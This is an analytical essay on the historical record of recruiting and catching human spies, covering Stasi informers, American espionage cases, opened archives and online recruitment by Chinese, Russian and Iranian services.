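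The record of American efforts to recruit Soviet officers has a similar gap. While hunting for the spy who turned out to be Hanssen, the FBI offered large sums to former Soviet intelligence officers who might be able to identify him. One of them eventually sold the FBI material from Hanssen's KGB file, reportedly for $7 million. That sale is far better documented than the refusals before it, so it does not give a success rate. It is also a poor guide to what a serving officer would do, because a retired officer with a file to sell can make one delivery and leave the country without having to go back to work.

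The FBI and the CIA also worked together in the 1980s to recruit Soviet officials in Washington. Two KGB officers at the embassy, Valery Martynov and Sergei Motorin, spied for the Americans. Their names are public because Hanssen and Aldrich Ames betrayed them and the Soviet Union executed them. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of officials the Americans cultivated without result.

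It would be hard to decide whom to count as a target. The book *Spy Swap* describes how the promotion of a source code-named JOGGER gave one FBI squad a good way to spot new arrivals who worked for Yakushkin, the KGB's chief in Washington. A count might include every new arrival the squad identified, or only those whom somebody later befriended. Yakushkin was extremely cautious at work but less so in private, and one of his two mistresses was an American whom the FBI had supplied. This certainly got the FBI close to him, but it did not amount to a recruitment pitch.

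The Stasi's files should be a better source, because they cover people who refused as well as people who agreed. But the law school's finding that 35 per cent of the files on refusals held nothing persuasive doesn't show what share of candidates refused. Müller-Enbergs reports that the same 1973 study found that only 34 per cent of the cases it examined showed the candidate's own willingness to cooperate. Officers often approached candidates without much idea of whether they would agree.

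Even a complete count of East German refusals would be a poor guide to foreign spying. *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*, a reader on the Stasi from Germany's federal archives, gives fear of refusing as one reason people agreed to work for the secret police. Those who refused did not know what would happen to them. Some people who would have turned down a foreign intelligence officer at a trade fair must have said yes to the Stasi.

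By the 1980s, according to the Bundesarchiv reader, many Stasi informers were telling friends or pastors about their work or gradually withdrawing from it. An informer who had told other people was useless to the Stasi, so it broke off contact and closed the file, although it sometimes went on to persecute the person. A reluctant informer could therefore accept the pitch and get out later by telling someone.

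Losses after the pitch were high in prisons too. Müller-Enbergs writes that in the late 1980s the Stasi used 68 per cent of its cell informers for three months or less. Most left for reasons such as release, amnesty or exposure by fellow prisoners, but 11 per cent refused to continue because they feared for their safety. Among army conscripts, most informers stopped when their military service ended, partly because the local Stasi office no longer needed them and partly because they no longer wanted to inform. All these people would count as successes if success were measured by signatures.

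### Fifty-seven Americans in 69 years

Since nobody can count the approaches, the next best option is to compare known recruits with the number of people a foreign service might have wanted. Foreign services recruited 57 of the Americans in Herbig's study, which covers 1947 to 2015. Dividing her counts by the length of each period gives about 0.8 recruits a year before 1980, 1.5 a year in the 1980s and 0.6 a year from 1990. Recruits made up a smaller share of American spies in the 1980s than in either of the other periods only because the number of volunteers grew even faster than the number of recruits.

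The US government counted about 4.2 million people as eligible for a security clearance in 2015. Because that number varied in earlier decades and millions of people have joined and left, this estimate compares the 57 known recruits with the total years people held clearances. As a rough guess, an average of three million people held clearances throughout the 69-year period. That gives 207 million person-years, or one known recruit for every 3.6 million person-years. At that rate, an agency with 10,000 cleared employees would have one known case about every 360 years.

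Some of the 57 had no clearance when they began, so the true rate for people with clearances is lower on that account. But the count also leaves out recruits whom the authorities never discovered or never made public, which pushes the true rate up. Even if the authorities had found only one in ten, foreign services would have recruited 570 Americans, or one for every 360,000 years of clearance-holding, and recruited spies would still be very rare.

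None of this shows how often an approach succeeds. Foreign services would have succeeded half the time if they pitched 114 Americans to recruit those 57, but only one time in a thousand if they pitched 57,000. The comparison with clearance holders would be the same in both cases, because almost all of those millions of people either never met a foreign intelligence officer or met one who didn't ask them for anything.

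### Agents who belonged to the other side

A service's own count of its agents may be too high. The Canadian policeman seemed to pass every stage, since he answered, kept meeting the officers and took their money. The KGB could have counted him as a successful recruit until the Canadians exposed him.

Volunteers can add names to a list of agents in the same way. In 1978 Arthur Lindberg, a US Navy lieutenant commander, offered the Soviets details of American submarine detection while under the control of the Naval Investigative Service. According to *Spy Swap*, the operation, code-named LEMONADE, caught three KGB officers at one of the hiding places he used to pass material. Lindberg would have appeared on a list of agents, but he does not count toward yield because he volunteered.

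The CIA made this mistake on a much larger scale in Cuba. In June 1987, Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected in Vienna and told the CIA that nearly all the Cubans it thought it had recruited were working for Havana. Cuban state television soon broadcast film of American officers at work in Cuba and presented more than two dozen of the false agents as heroes. The CIA has not published a list of its Cuban agents from those years, so outsiders cannot calculate the exact proportion who were false.

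The evidence about East Germany emerged only after the state collapsed. Markus Wolf, the former head of the Stasi's foreign branch, claimed that by the late 1980s every CIA agent in the country had either worked for the Stasi from the start or changed sides. Wolf had a motive to boast, and he had retired in 1986. He may have exaggerated, but he did not invent the claim, since American officials later conceded that East German double agents had deceived the CIA.

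False agents can be hard to spot because their controllers usually give them real documents of little value to deliver. The last stage of the formula therefore needs a stricter test than accuracy. An officer has to ask whether the material harms the side it came from, and he may not know for years. False agents also tend to accumulate. Suppose a service starts with ten real agents and ten false ones, and each year loses a quarter of the real ones to arrest, exhaustion or loss of access, but none of the false ones. After five years it has two or three real agents and ten false ones. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism could help explain how the other side might come to control most of a network even if most of the original recruits were real.

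Careless counting can have a similar effect without any deception by an opponent. The Stasi's overall category of informers included people who only lent it a flat, a postal address or a telephone number. BStU, the agency that kept the Stasi's files, sampled these cases after the historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk challenged the published totals. It left out his question about how to count the foreign branch's informers because it lacked the data to answer it. In 2008 Müller-Enbergs had already raised the estimate of informers active in 1989 from 174,000 to about 189,000, as DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported. Researchers with access to the files could still disagree about such totals two decades later, so a working service's figure for its own agents deserves some suspicion.

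These errors all make yield look higher than it was. Counting only exposed agents makes it look lower, because it leaves out agents who were never caught. The errors may not cancel out. In 1986, a count of the CIA's agents in Cuba based on its own files would have been far too high, and there may have been few undiscovered real agents to offset the error.

### Do people refuse, or do services seldom ask?

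Recruited agents may be scarce because most people would refuse, or because services ask very few people and choose them carefully. The Stasi offers the best chance to compare these explanations, because a single organisation recruited from groups with very different amounts of freedom to say no:

| Group in the 1980s | Approximate density of Stasi informers |
|---|---|
| Prisoners awaiting trial | One for every 4 to 7 prisoners |
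| East Germans generally | One for every 90 citizens |
| West Germans | One for every 20,000 inhabitants |

The first figure comes from Müller-Enbergs and the second from Bundesarchiv's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS*. The third is West Germany's population of about 62 million divided by the number of West German informers active shortly before the collapse, which Gedenkbibliothek's *Deutschland einig Spitzelland* (2010) puts at roughly 3,000.

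This appears to strongly support the view that people resist when they can. Prisoners, who were the least free to refuse, informed in large numbers, while West Germans hardly ever worked for the Stasi. Some of the difference probably also reflects what the Stasi asked for, since informing on a cellmate is a lesser act than treason.

But the Stasi also wanted very different numbers of people from each group. It aimed to have at least one informer in every workplace and sleeping area of its prisons. In West Germany it wanted people with access to something valuable, not an informer in every block of flats. Within East Germany, according to Gedenkbibliothek, it used especially many informers in districts with serious problems. People there were not obviously the most willing to help, so demand seems to explain that pattern better than willingness does.

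Poland's secret police also recruited at home under a communist government, but had only one informer for every 234 inhabitants. Poles may have refused more often than East Germans, or the Polish service may have asked fewer of them, and the ratio is consistent with either explanation.

Other evidence also suggests that foreign services ask too few people to find everyone who would agree. Volunteers outnumbered recruits by about two to one in Herbig's study, and the foreign services had either never noticed these volunteers or never risked asking them. Officers may also have had fewer chances over time to meet Americans easily. Before 1980, 41 per cent of the spies in the study began spying outside the United States, where the FBI could not watch foreign officers as closely, compared with 18 per cent from 1990. These percentages include volunteers, so they are only indirect evidence about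 recruitment.

The view that services choose carefully has less support. Few services have had more power to investigate candidates than the Stasi, yet its officers often failed to check them properly. A foreign officer who sees a target over lunch once a month has much less information, so even a cautious service may choose badly.

The two explanations are connected, because people who refuse may report the approach. Suppose that one pitch in four succeeds and that one in five of the people who refuse will report it. A service then faces three refusals for each agent it gains, and the chance that none of the three reports the pitch is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. If only one pitch in twenty succeeds, there are 19 refusals for each agent, and the chance that nobody reports falls to about 1.4 per cent. These rates are invented, but they show why a service that expects reluctance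 will ask very few people. In the Canadian case, even one apparent success led to the expulsion of 13 diplomats.

Both explanations are therefore probably right, and reluctance may limit recruitment in large part by discouraging officers from asking. The historical record cannot show how many people would have agreed if officers could have asked without risk. A recruiter who could approach thousands of people at little risk might do well even if nearly all of them refused. An acceptance rate of one in 500 would be hopeless for an officer working under embassy cover, but at that rate 10,000 messages would still produce 20 people willing to talk.

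## How often agents are caught, and how soon

A recruiter who finds twenty willing people still has to keep them hidden. American cases provide the fullest figures on how long that lasts. Herbig recorded how long each of the 209 people in her study spied:

| How long the person spied | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before passing anything | 6 (9%) | 29 (39%) | 19 (28%) |
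| Less than one year | 14 (20%) | 10 (13%) | 14 (21%) |
| One year to just under five | 23 (34%) | 16 (22%) | 22 (33%) |
| Five years or more | 25 (37%) | 19 (26%) | 12 (18%) |

Herbig calls the steady fall in long careers heartening for American counterintelligence, but part of it disappears if people who never passed any secrets are excluded. Among those who did, the share who lasted five years or more was about the same for people who began in the 1980s (42 per cent) as for those who began earlier (40 per cent), and fell to 25 per cent for those who began later. In the 1980s the FBI caught far more beginners before they passed anything than it had in earlier decades.

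The lower figure for the latest group may reflect when the study ended. Nobody who began in 2011 or later could have spied for five years by the end of 2015. But only six people on Herbig's list began that late, and leaving them out would raise the share of long careers only from 18 to 20 per cent. The people missing from the list matter more, because a study published in 2017 could not include someone in the latest group who began in 2005 and escaped notice until 2020.

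Long espionage careers in the earlier groups have had much more time to come to light. Nine of the people who began spying before 1980 remained free until 1990 or later. Dongfan Chung, an engineer, began passing information to China in 1979, and the FBI arrested him in 2006. A study that ended in 1989 would have missed all nine and made American counterintelligence look quicker than it was. It's too early to tell whether long careers have really become rarer since 1990.

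### The risk for one agent and for several

The 48 people in the latest group who passed information still allow a rough estimate of risk. The simplest model assumes that spying ends at the same rate, *r*, for everyone, whatever the cause and however long the person has been spying. The chance of still spying after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). With *r* set at 0.28 a year, about 12 of the 48 would stop within a year, 24 or 25 would last between one and five years, and 12 would last longer. The actual numbers were 14, 22 and 12, so the model fits fairly well.

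At that rate, a spy's career has a 24 per cent chance of ending in any given year, half of all spies' careers end within two and a half years, and the average career lasts about three years and seven months.

For several agents who face independent risks, the chances multiply:

| Number of agents | All still in place after one month | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 76% | 25% |
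| 2 | 95% | 57% | 6% |
| 5 | 89% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 79% | 6% | Almost nil |

Someone who needs five agents in place for a year would therefore fail three times in four, and could expect the first loss after eight or nine months, but would succeed almost nine times in ten if they needed the agents for only a month. The one-month figures are the least certain, because Herbig groups together all careers shorter than a year and the danger may be greatest in the first few weeks.

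The table also leaves out the 19 people whom the authorities stopped before they passed anything. If each new agent faced that risk too, the chance that all five would start successfully and last a year would fall to about 5 per cent. That figure is probably too low for recruits, since many of the 19 had offered themselves to the FBI by mistake.

Several other features of the data make the risk look higher than it was. The data omit undiscovered spies, who may have lasted longest. Some spies stopped because they lost their access, retired or got scared, so the rate at which spying ended overstates the rate at which spies were caught. The latest group also includes people who gave secrets to the press, which alerts the authorities at once to a leak. By Herbig's dates, the army arrested Bradley (now Chelsea) Manning only six months after the leaks began.

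Recorded spying careers can also be shorter than the real ones because investigators cannot establish when the spying began. The Local's *Court jails Russian spy couple* (2013) reports that the trial of two Russian agents in Germany could clarify only the last three years of their activities. Researchers also make mistakes. Taylor and Snow write that Aldrich Ames began spying in 1991, about three years before his arrest, but Herbig dates the start to April 1985, almost nine years before it.

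Other errors make the risk look too low. The FBI may know about a spy long before it arrests him. John Yai, a Los Angeles businessman, worked for North Korea for just over five years by the dates in Herbig's list, but the FBI had been investigating him for seven. For about two years, Nathaniel Nicholson carried messages to Russian officers for his imprisoned father, a former CIA officer. He appeared to be undetected, but during that time the FBI tapped his telephone, followed him abroad and photocopied the notebook in which he kept his codes.

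An agent can be caught long after he stops spying, and he can still identify the people who recruited him. Robert Lipka began selling secrets from the National Security Agency in 1965 and left the agency two years later, but the FBI did not arrest him until 1996.

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. In all three of Herbig's groups, the spying of those who had passed information was more likely to end in the first year than in an average year of the next four. Careless people may drop out early, or spies may get better with practice. Either way, a single rate understates the danger to a new agent and overstates it for an experienced one.

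The least realistic assumption is that agents are caught independently of one another, because they often share handlers, couriers or codes. After John Walker's former wife reported him, the FBI arrested him, his brother, his son and his friend Jerry Whitworth between 20 May and 3 June 1985. Over three days in September 1998, it arrested five Americans working for Cuba.

If five agents are always caught together rather than independently, the chance that all of them last a year rises from 25 to 76 per cent, because they face one shared risk instead of five separate ones. But the chance of losing all five within a year also rises, from less than 0.1 per cent to 24 per cent. Each agent's own risk would probably rise too, since any member of a shared network can confess or lead the police to the others.

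### Checking the record against opened archives

Once-secret archives can show how many agents the courts missed. During the 1940s, US Army codebreakers began working on telegrams between Moscow and Soviet intelligence officers abroad, in a project later called Venona. They eventually read all or part of about 3,000. After the government released the decrypts in 1995, the historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr counted 349 citizens and residents of the United States who had secretly worked with Soviet intelligence. They could identify fewer than half by their real names.

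Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, copied extracts from the agency's files into notebooks in the 1990s. Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev used these notebooks to raise the total to about 500. Some of these people may have been less committed than their Soviet contacts claimed, but only a small fraction were convicted of espionage.

One reason is that the government would not reveal how it had identified them. Taylor and Snow note that it prosecuted even Julius Rosenberg without its most damaging evidence, to protect sensitive methods. Theodore Hall, a physicist who had given the Soviet Union secrets from the atomic bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was never charged. The decrypts identified him and the FBI questioned him in 1951, but the public learned what he had done only in the 1990s.

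A study based on convictions would therefore miss most of the Soviet Union's wartime sources. But many of them had stopped being useful long before anyone could have tried them. In 1945 Elizabeth Bentley, a courier for Soviet networks in Washington, went to the FBI and named dozens of people. Moscow soon learned of her defection and ordered its officers to break off contact with the sources she knew. This ended their work as agents, though most of them never went to prison.

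The German archives cover more agents over a longer period. Herbstritt estimates that about 12,000 West Germans worked for the Stasi during the 40 years of division, and that about 3,000 of them, a quarter, were still doing so in the late 1980s, shortly before East Germany collapsed. West German counterintelligence had caught others, including many of the 58 secretaries exposed by 1987.

Herbstritt, citing the federal prosecutor Joachim Lampe and other sources, writes that the authorities investigated about 7,000 East German intelligence officers and agents during the 1990s. About 3,000 of them were West German agents, and prosecutors charged roughly 500. Even if the courts had convicted everyone charged, that would be only about 4 per cent of the 12,000.

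The law explains part of the gap. The limitation period had expired in most older cases, and prosecutors used their discretion to drop many others. A government answer to the Bundestag, the German parliament, recorded 995 investigations for treason and espionage offences still open in November 1991, but only 12 convictions since unification the year before. Judges later ruled, according to The Independent, that East Germans who had spied only from East Germany were protected from prosecution and that those who had been active in the West should receive lenient treatment.

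Courts could still be severe with West Germans. In *Die Strafverfolgung von DDR-Unrecht*, Marxen, Werle and Schäfter (2007) examined a sample of 31 prison sentences in these espionage cases. All 12 East Germans received suspended sentences, but eight of the 19 other defendants received five years or more.

Even the opened archives are incomplete. The Stasi's foreign branch destroyed almost all its files in the first half of 1990, and investigators had to rely on material that survived elsewhere. According to Gedenkbibliothek's *Deutschland einig Spitzelland Teil II* (2011), the surviving card index has gaps, so some agents recruited in later years have escaped exposure.

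The totals nevertheless allow a rough estimate of how long these agents lasted. If the network always had about 3,000 members, its agents worked a combined 120,000 years over the 40 years, an average of ten years for each of the 12,000 agents. Stasi-Mediathek, which publishes records from the Stasi archive, reports that the foreign branch alone had about 1,550 West German agents in 1989 and an estimated 6,000 over 40 years. If that network was always the same size, its agents also lasted about ten years on average.

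The networks probably changed size over time. If the whole network averaged half its final size, the average career would be five years, still longer than the American estimate of about three years and seven months. The two figures would match only if the network had averaged fewer than 1,100 agents. The comparison is also weaker because an agent on file may have done very little, and some did not know whom they were serving. But it suggests that the American data, which contain only exposed spies, make careers look too short.

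Arrests in West Germany also seem to have been far too few to produce a yearly rate of 0.28. At that rate, a network of 3,000 would lose more than 800 agents a year. The Los Angeles Times' *Secretary Who Spied for Soviets Gets Eight Yrs* (1987) describes a spy scandal in Bonn in August 1985 that involved 15 suspected Soviet-bloc agents. One was Margret Hoeke, a secretary in the president's office who admitted spying for a Soviet agent for 15 years. Even if all 15 suspects had worked for the Stasi, they would have made up only 0.5 per cent of its network.

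### How agents are exposed

Agents can do very little to protect themselves from a traitor in the service they work for. The KGB arrested Adolf Tolkachev in June 1985, six and a half years after his first meeting with a CIA officer. His officers spent hours making sure that nobody had followed them, but this could not stop Edward Lee Howard, a trainee whom the CIA had dismissed, from telling the KGB about the operation. Ames's list of the CIA's Soviet agents did far more damage, and Taylor and Snow estimate that his reports led to at least ten deaths.

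The same thing can happen to a spy who betrays others. Robert Hanssen began spying in 1979 and continued, with long breaks, until the FBI arrested him in 2001. He had tried to hide his identity even from the Russians, but the FBI identified him from KGB papers it bought from a former Russian officer. Defectors can also expose people in several countries at once. The Local reports that German security services found the Russian couple after a tip from the FBI, which had uncovered Russian agents in the United States.

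The collapse of a state can have a similar effect. The FBI arrested Kurt Stand, his wife Theresa Squillacote and their friend James Clark in October 1997, seven years after East Germany, the country they had spied for, ceased to exist. Stand had begun spying in 1972. An agent's safety depends on how well the service guards its files, even after the service has stopped giving orders.

Undercover police are a greater danger to volunteers. Taylor and Snow found at least 16 people since 1976 who telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy to offer secrets. In every case FBI officers met them, bought what they had and arrested them. Another volunteer, Robert Haguewood, told a stranger in a bar that he wanted to sell secrets to the Soviets, and the stranger was an off-duty policeman.

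The FBI can also make the first approach. Robert Hoffman, a recently retired Navy submarine specialist, attracted its attention by travelling to Belarus and boasting online that he had visited the president. In 2012 the FBI sent him a letter under the name of a Russian, Vladimir, offering to pay for his expertise. He agreed within hours and left three sets of secrets in a hollow at the base of a tree in a Virginia park. A court sentenced him to 30 years in prison.

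Taylor and Snow think a change in the law made such operations more effective. Before 1978, American presidents could authorise wiretaps for national security without a warrant, but courts sometimes rejected the evidence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act created a special court that could approve surveillance in secret. Approved surveillances rose from an average of 177 a year in 1965–1974 to 530 a year in 1980–1994. Excluding defectors, 23 per cent of the spies detected up to 1977 were caught at their first attempt, compared with 38 per cent of those detected later.

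The new law probably helped, but the influx of young, careless volunteers in the 1980s would have raised the share caught at the first attempt even if the FBI had not gotten better at finding careful spies.

Agents also have to communicate, which creates records they do not control. Hassan Abujihaad, an American sailor, was in contact by email with a jihadist website in London. When police there raided its founder's house, they found a disk containing the planned movements of a US Navy battle group that included Abujihaad's ship. A former roommate later told investigators how Abujihaad had reacted to the founder's arrest, and the authorities arrested Abujihaad in March 2007.

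Friends and colleagues often notice something but don't report it. Forty-four of the 209 people in Herbig's study reportedly showed unexplained wealth while they were spying. Ames paid $540,000 in cash for a house while earning a salary of $62,000. Taylor and Snow write that the FBI was looking for a spy in the CIA as early as 1987, gave up in 1989, started again in 1991 and identified Ames in March 1993. It then needed almost another year to gather enough evidence for a trial.

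Clyde Conrad, an American sergeant in West Germany, was even less discreet. He sold NATO war plans to Hungary, showed off his gold coin collection and hinted to friends that he was involved in something illegal (Camp, 2019, *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies*). He asked at least four army colleagues to join a moneymaking scheme, and none of them reported him. One later told investigators he had assumed that Conrad, like almost everyone else in the army then, "had something going". Conrad joined the spy ring in the mid-1970s and stayed free until August 1988.

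A 1994 survey that Herbig cites may explain some of this silence. It asked members of the public what people should do if they saw someone breaking security rules. About half said to report it immediately, and the rest said to advise the person to stop first. People in later focus groups said they would overcome their reluctance to report if the behaviour was clearly a serious threat. But Conrad's colleagues thought they were seeing an ordinary racket rather than a serious threat.

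There is no reliable way to tell which of these routes exposes the most agents. Herbig notes that public accounts are often deliberately vague about how counterintelligence officers found a spy. Prosecutors can present a confession or a suspicious bank deposit in court but usually can't reveal a source inside a foreign service, so the public record probably overstates the role of routine detective work.

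### Why some networks last and others collapse

Britain caught or controlled almost every agent Germany sent there during the Second World War. Many arrived by parachute or small boat in 1940 and 1941, poorly prepared and carrying false papers. The Security Service, MI5, gave some of those it captured the choice of working as double agents. Those who agreed helped it meet new arrivals. British codebreakers could read many messages sent by the Abwehr, German military intelligence, and check whether it believed the double agents' reports.

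John Masterman, who chaired the committee that supervised the double agents, later wrote that the British had in effect run Germany's espionage system in Britain. German records captured after the war largely supported his claim. One agent who avoided capture, a Dutchman using the name Jan Willem ter Braak, ran out of money and shot himself in a Cambridge air-raid shelter in 1941.

Yet MI5 did not catch Kim Philby, Anthony Blunt, Guy Burgess, Donald Maclean or John Cairncross during the war, though all five were spying for the Soviet Union and Blunt worked for MI5. These men used their real names and had respectable jobs and friends who vouched for them, while most of the German agents were strangers in a country where everyone needed an identity card and a ration book. The British also read far more German than Soviet intelligence traffic and had less reason to look for Soviet spies after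 the Soviet Union became an ally in 1941.

Most of the German agents were foreigners sent into Britain, so they had no British loyalty to betray. Their capture shows how quickly a hostile service can lose planted agents, but it is weaker evidence about treason by trusted insiders, who can carry on with their usual work and don't need a false identity.

The CIA also lost insiders quickly in China. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the agency's sources between late 2010 and the end of 2012, and had killed at least a dozen of them. Officials told the newspaper that this had undone years of work. The CIA has not revealed how many sources it had there, so the share it lost is unknown.

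American investigators disagreed about the cause. Some suspected a traitor and looked closely at Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer. He pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to give China defence information, but prosecutors did not publicly blame him for the deaths. Other investigators thought China had broken into the covert internet system that officers used to contact their sources. Either explanation would explain so many losses in so short a time, because a traitor's list or a shared communications system can expose people who have never met.

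Strict policing does not guarantee that spies are caught quickly. Between 1966 and 1970 the Stasi arrested four employees of the East German ruling party's Central Committee on suspicion of spying for the West. At least three had been spying for years. They included a telephone technician and the driver who served the party's top leaders, both of whom worked for the CIA and had ordinary reasons to be in the building.

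Detection also depends on whether the people in charge are willing to suspect their own staff. From October 1943 to March 1944, Elyesa Bazna, the British ambassador's valet in Turkey, photographed thousands of secret documents and sold them to Germany. When the British began to suspect a leak, Camp writes, the Foreign Office kept MI5 out of the inquiry because of a long-running quarrel over who should handle security abroad. The ambassador ruled out Bazna because he thought him too stupid to be a spy. Bazna never stood trial for espionage.

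## Recruitment online and agents hired for a single task

Most of the agents described so far met an officer in person before they betrayed much. Recruiters can now find people online. Officers posing as consultants or headhunters, most of them apparently Chinese, use professional networks such as LinkedIn to write to people with access to sensitive information. Russian and Iranian services use messaging apps such as Telegram to hire strangers for surveillance, vandalism or arson. A person hired for one or a few such jobs is a *single-use agent*, and the service does not much mind if the police catch them.

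### Consultants on professional networks

Between January and October 2017, a team at Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, investigated Chinese activity on LinkedIn and similar sites. stol.it's *Massive Spionage Chinas über soziale Netzwerke* reports that the team found attempts to contact more than 10,000 Germans and presumed it had missed many others. China has denied similar allegations, according to the BBC's *German spy agency warns of Chinese LinkedIn espionage*. For Britain, the University of Portsmouth quotes Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, as saying that MI5 had seen over 10,000 disguised approaches by foreign spies on professional networks. His figure covers spies from any country and counts approaches rather than people, so one person contacted three times might count three times.

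The BfV's figure counts the people approached, a number that is missing for older forms of recruitment. But it covers only the first contact. Neither service has said how many people replied or how many disclosed anything.

In *Geostrategically motivated co-option of social media* (2019), Mika Aaltola of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs reconstructed the later steps from public cases and from messages sent to Finnish foreign policy experts. A recruiter with a fake profile praises the target's expertise and offers a fair sum for a short report. One such profile was in the name of "Laeticia Chen", supposedly a successful manager at a Chinese research centre. The next report has to be more detailed, and soon the client wants only information the target couldn't have found through Google. The client then tells targets who handle confidential papers that photographs of those papers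 would pay better. Fairly early on, the client also offers a free trip to China, where officers can judge how valuable the target is. By the end the target knows the work is illicit, and the payments already accepted serve as unspoken blackmail.

Online messages take so little effort to send that a service could get very poor results from a campaign and still find it worth continuing. So it isn't safe to infer, as Aaltola does, that the campaign must have been successful from China's point of view because it was still going on. Asking online is also less dangerous than asking in person was for officers under embassy cover. Canada expelled 13 Soviet diplomats over one attempt to recruit a policeman, whereas the BfV responded to 10,000 attempts by publishing details of eight fake accounts. Fear of being reported probably kept many officers from asking at all, but it is a much weaker deterrent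 online.

Mass contact also has drawbacks. Aaltola points out that the target country will probably notice it and can have its own people answer the messages, so recruiters have to screen everyone who seems promising. It also reaches people who are unlikely to cooperate. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, reports that after its reporters published an investigation into Chinese repression abroad, two supposed consultancies offered to work with them.

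Known convictions are few compared with the number of approaches. Of the 70 European cases in the Swedish study of convicted spies, China was behind only six, according to Nordic Defence Sector. The study covers 20 countries, and those six cases may not have begun online. Even if all six spies had been among the Germans the BfV identified, that would be one conviction for about every 1,700 people contacted.

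But convictions are a strict test, because writing a report from public sources is legal in many countries, and some people with access accept such work. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean working for Chinese intelligence, obtained reports from people who worked for the US Army, the State Department and the Air Force. ClearanceJobs' *Chinese Intel Addicted to LinkedIn* (2020) puts the price at $2,000 each. Yeo pleaded guilty in July 2020 to acting as an unregistered foreign agent and received 14 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*. If the people who wrote for him believed they were doing ordinary consulting, they did not commit treason.

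### Kevin Mallory, from first message to arrest

Kevin Mallory went further, and the dates in his case are unusually clear because it went to trial. He had been a covert CIA officer and later worked for the DIA. He spoke fluent Mandarin and held a top-secret clearance until October 2012. By early 2017 he had gone years without a steady job. Dilanian (2019), in *How a $230,000 debt and a LinkedIn message led an ex-CIA officer*, reports that he was also months behind on his mortgage.

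An FBI agent's sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint* (Green, 2017) covers the next four months. In February 2017 a Chinese recruiter contacted Mallory online, interviewed him by phone over several days, and introduced him to Michael Yang, a client who said he worked for a Shanghai think tank. Mallory flew to Shanghai in March to meet Yang and received $10,000. He went again in April and came back with another $15,000 and a phone adapted for secret messages. On 21 April customs officers in Chicago found an undeclared $16,500 in his bags.

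By 3 May he had sent Yang two documents and explained that he had blacked out a top-secret marking on one of them. Two days later he wrote to Yang that "your object is to gain information, and my object is to be paid for". On 12 May he told American officials that he thought his Shanghai contacts were spies. On 24 May he showed the phone to FBI agents, expecting it to have deleted the secret messages, and was surprised when some appeared on the screen.

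The FBI arrested him on 22 June and found a hidden memory card holding eight classified documents. A jury convicted him in June 2018, and in May 2019 he was sentenced to 20 years in prison. The court set aside two of the counts because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage*.

At most about three months passed between the first message to Mallory and the first secrets he sent, and he was arrested seven weeks later. Stasi officers often spent longer than that checking a candidate before they spoke to him. Mallory's $25,000 was about 1 per cent of what Aldrich Ames allegedly received, though one of the documents Mallory prepared to send contained details that could identify people who had secretly helped the United States.

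The false identity contributed little to Mallory's recruitment. He had recruited agents for a living, and by his own account he soon concluded that Yang was an intelligence officer. The think-tank story got him to Shanghai, but when he sold the documents he knew he was dealing with an intelligence officer.

The case was less useful to a recruiter than its speed and price suggest, for two reasons. Mallory's clearance had ended more than four years earlier, so he could sell only what he had kept or remembered. He told the FBI that the Chinese had encouraged him to apply for a government job and would have liked him to regain access. To get anything newer he had to go through other people, which helped expose him. In March he asked former colleagues to put him in touch with a particular department. According to Dilanian, they became suspicious and contacted the CIA. Clyde Conrad's army friends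 had heard much stronger hints and told nobody, but people trained in intelligence probably recognise a recruited agent more readily than soldiers do.

It is hard to say how typical Mallory was, because a more careful man with the same debts might have sent the same documents and never appeared in court. In WABE's *People Are Looking At Your LinkedIn Profile. They Might Be Chinese Spies*, John Demers, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, called it unprecedented to have three espionage cases against former intelligence officers under way in one year. Mallory's was one of the three, and by then American officials had said that China was approaching thousands of people on LinkedIn.

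### Strangers hired through messaging apps

Tom Røseth told Science Norway that European governments have expelled more than 500 Russian diplomats, which has made it harder to spy under diplomatic cover. Mäkinen, a researcher at the University of Turku, writes that this forced Russia to find intermediaries for spying and sabotage. Some are criminals, some share Russia's views, and others are "gig workers" recruited on social media who just want the money.

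The Swedish study found the same change in the convictions it examined. Long infiltrations continue, but recruitment is now sometimes quicker and more opportunistic, and some people are hired for a limited assignment. Elina Elveborg Lindskog, who led the study, told Nordic Defence Sector that these are people "whom the instigator does not care if they get caught or not". Her colleague Anna Wagman Kåring gave the example of ordinary criminals in Poland whom Russia asks to spy on military equipment bound for Ukraine.

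These sources do not show how many people Russia has hired in this way. The Swedish study covers only espionage, so it may leave out a recruit who burned down a warehouse and was convicted of arson. Røseth describes the people recruited through social media as often young, struggling and frustrated, but the average age in the Swedish study is 48, probably because the study mixes them with much older insiders.

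Israel has published much fuller figures on Iran's recruits:

| Period | Count |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 13 serious cases, 27 Israelis indicted |
| 2025 | 120 incidents stopped, 25 people indicted |
| By July 2026 | More than 60 espionage indictments |
| October 2024 to October 2026, roughly | Nearly 100 Israelis arrested, eight sentenced |

The first two rows come from Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, as reported by Iran International and The Jerusalem Post. The third is a police figure in Israel National News' *Israel recruits rabbis to counter Iran's spy recruitment campaign* (2026). The last is from a Hebrew news article, Shalev (2026), in *What Has Happened to Them Since*. The rows overlap and count different things, so they can't be added together.

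The Shin Bet also said that Iranian attempts to recruit Israelis rose by 400 per cent in 2025, yet the number of people indicted fell slightly. Perhaps a smaller share of Israelis agreed, or the authorities stopped more recruits before they had done anything worth charging. Prosecutions may also have lagged behind arrests, or more recruits may have escaped notice. The published totals are consistent with all of these explanations.

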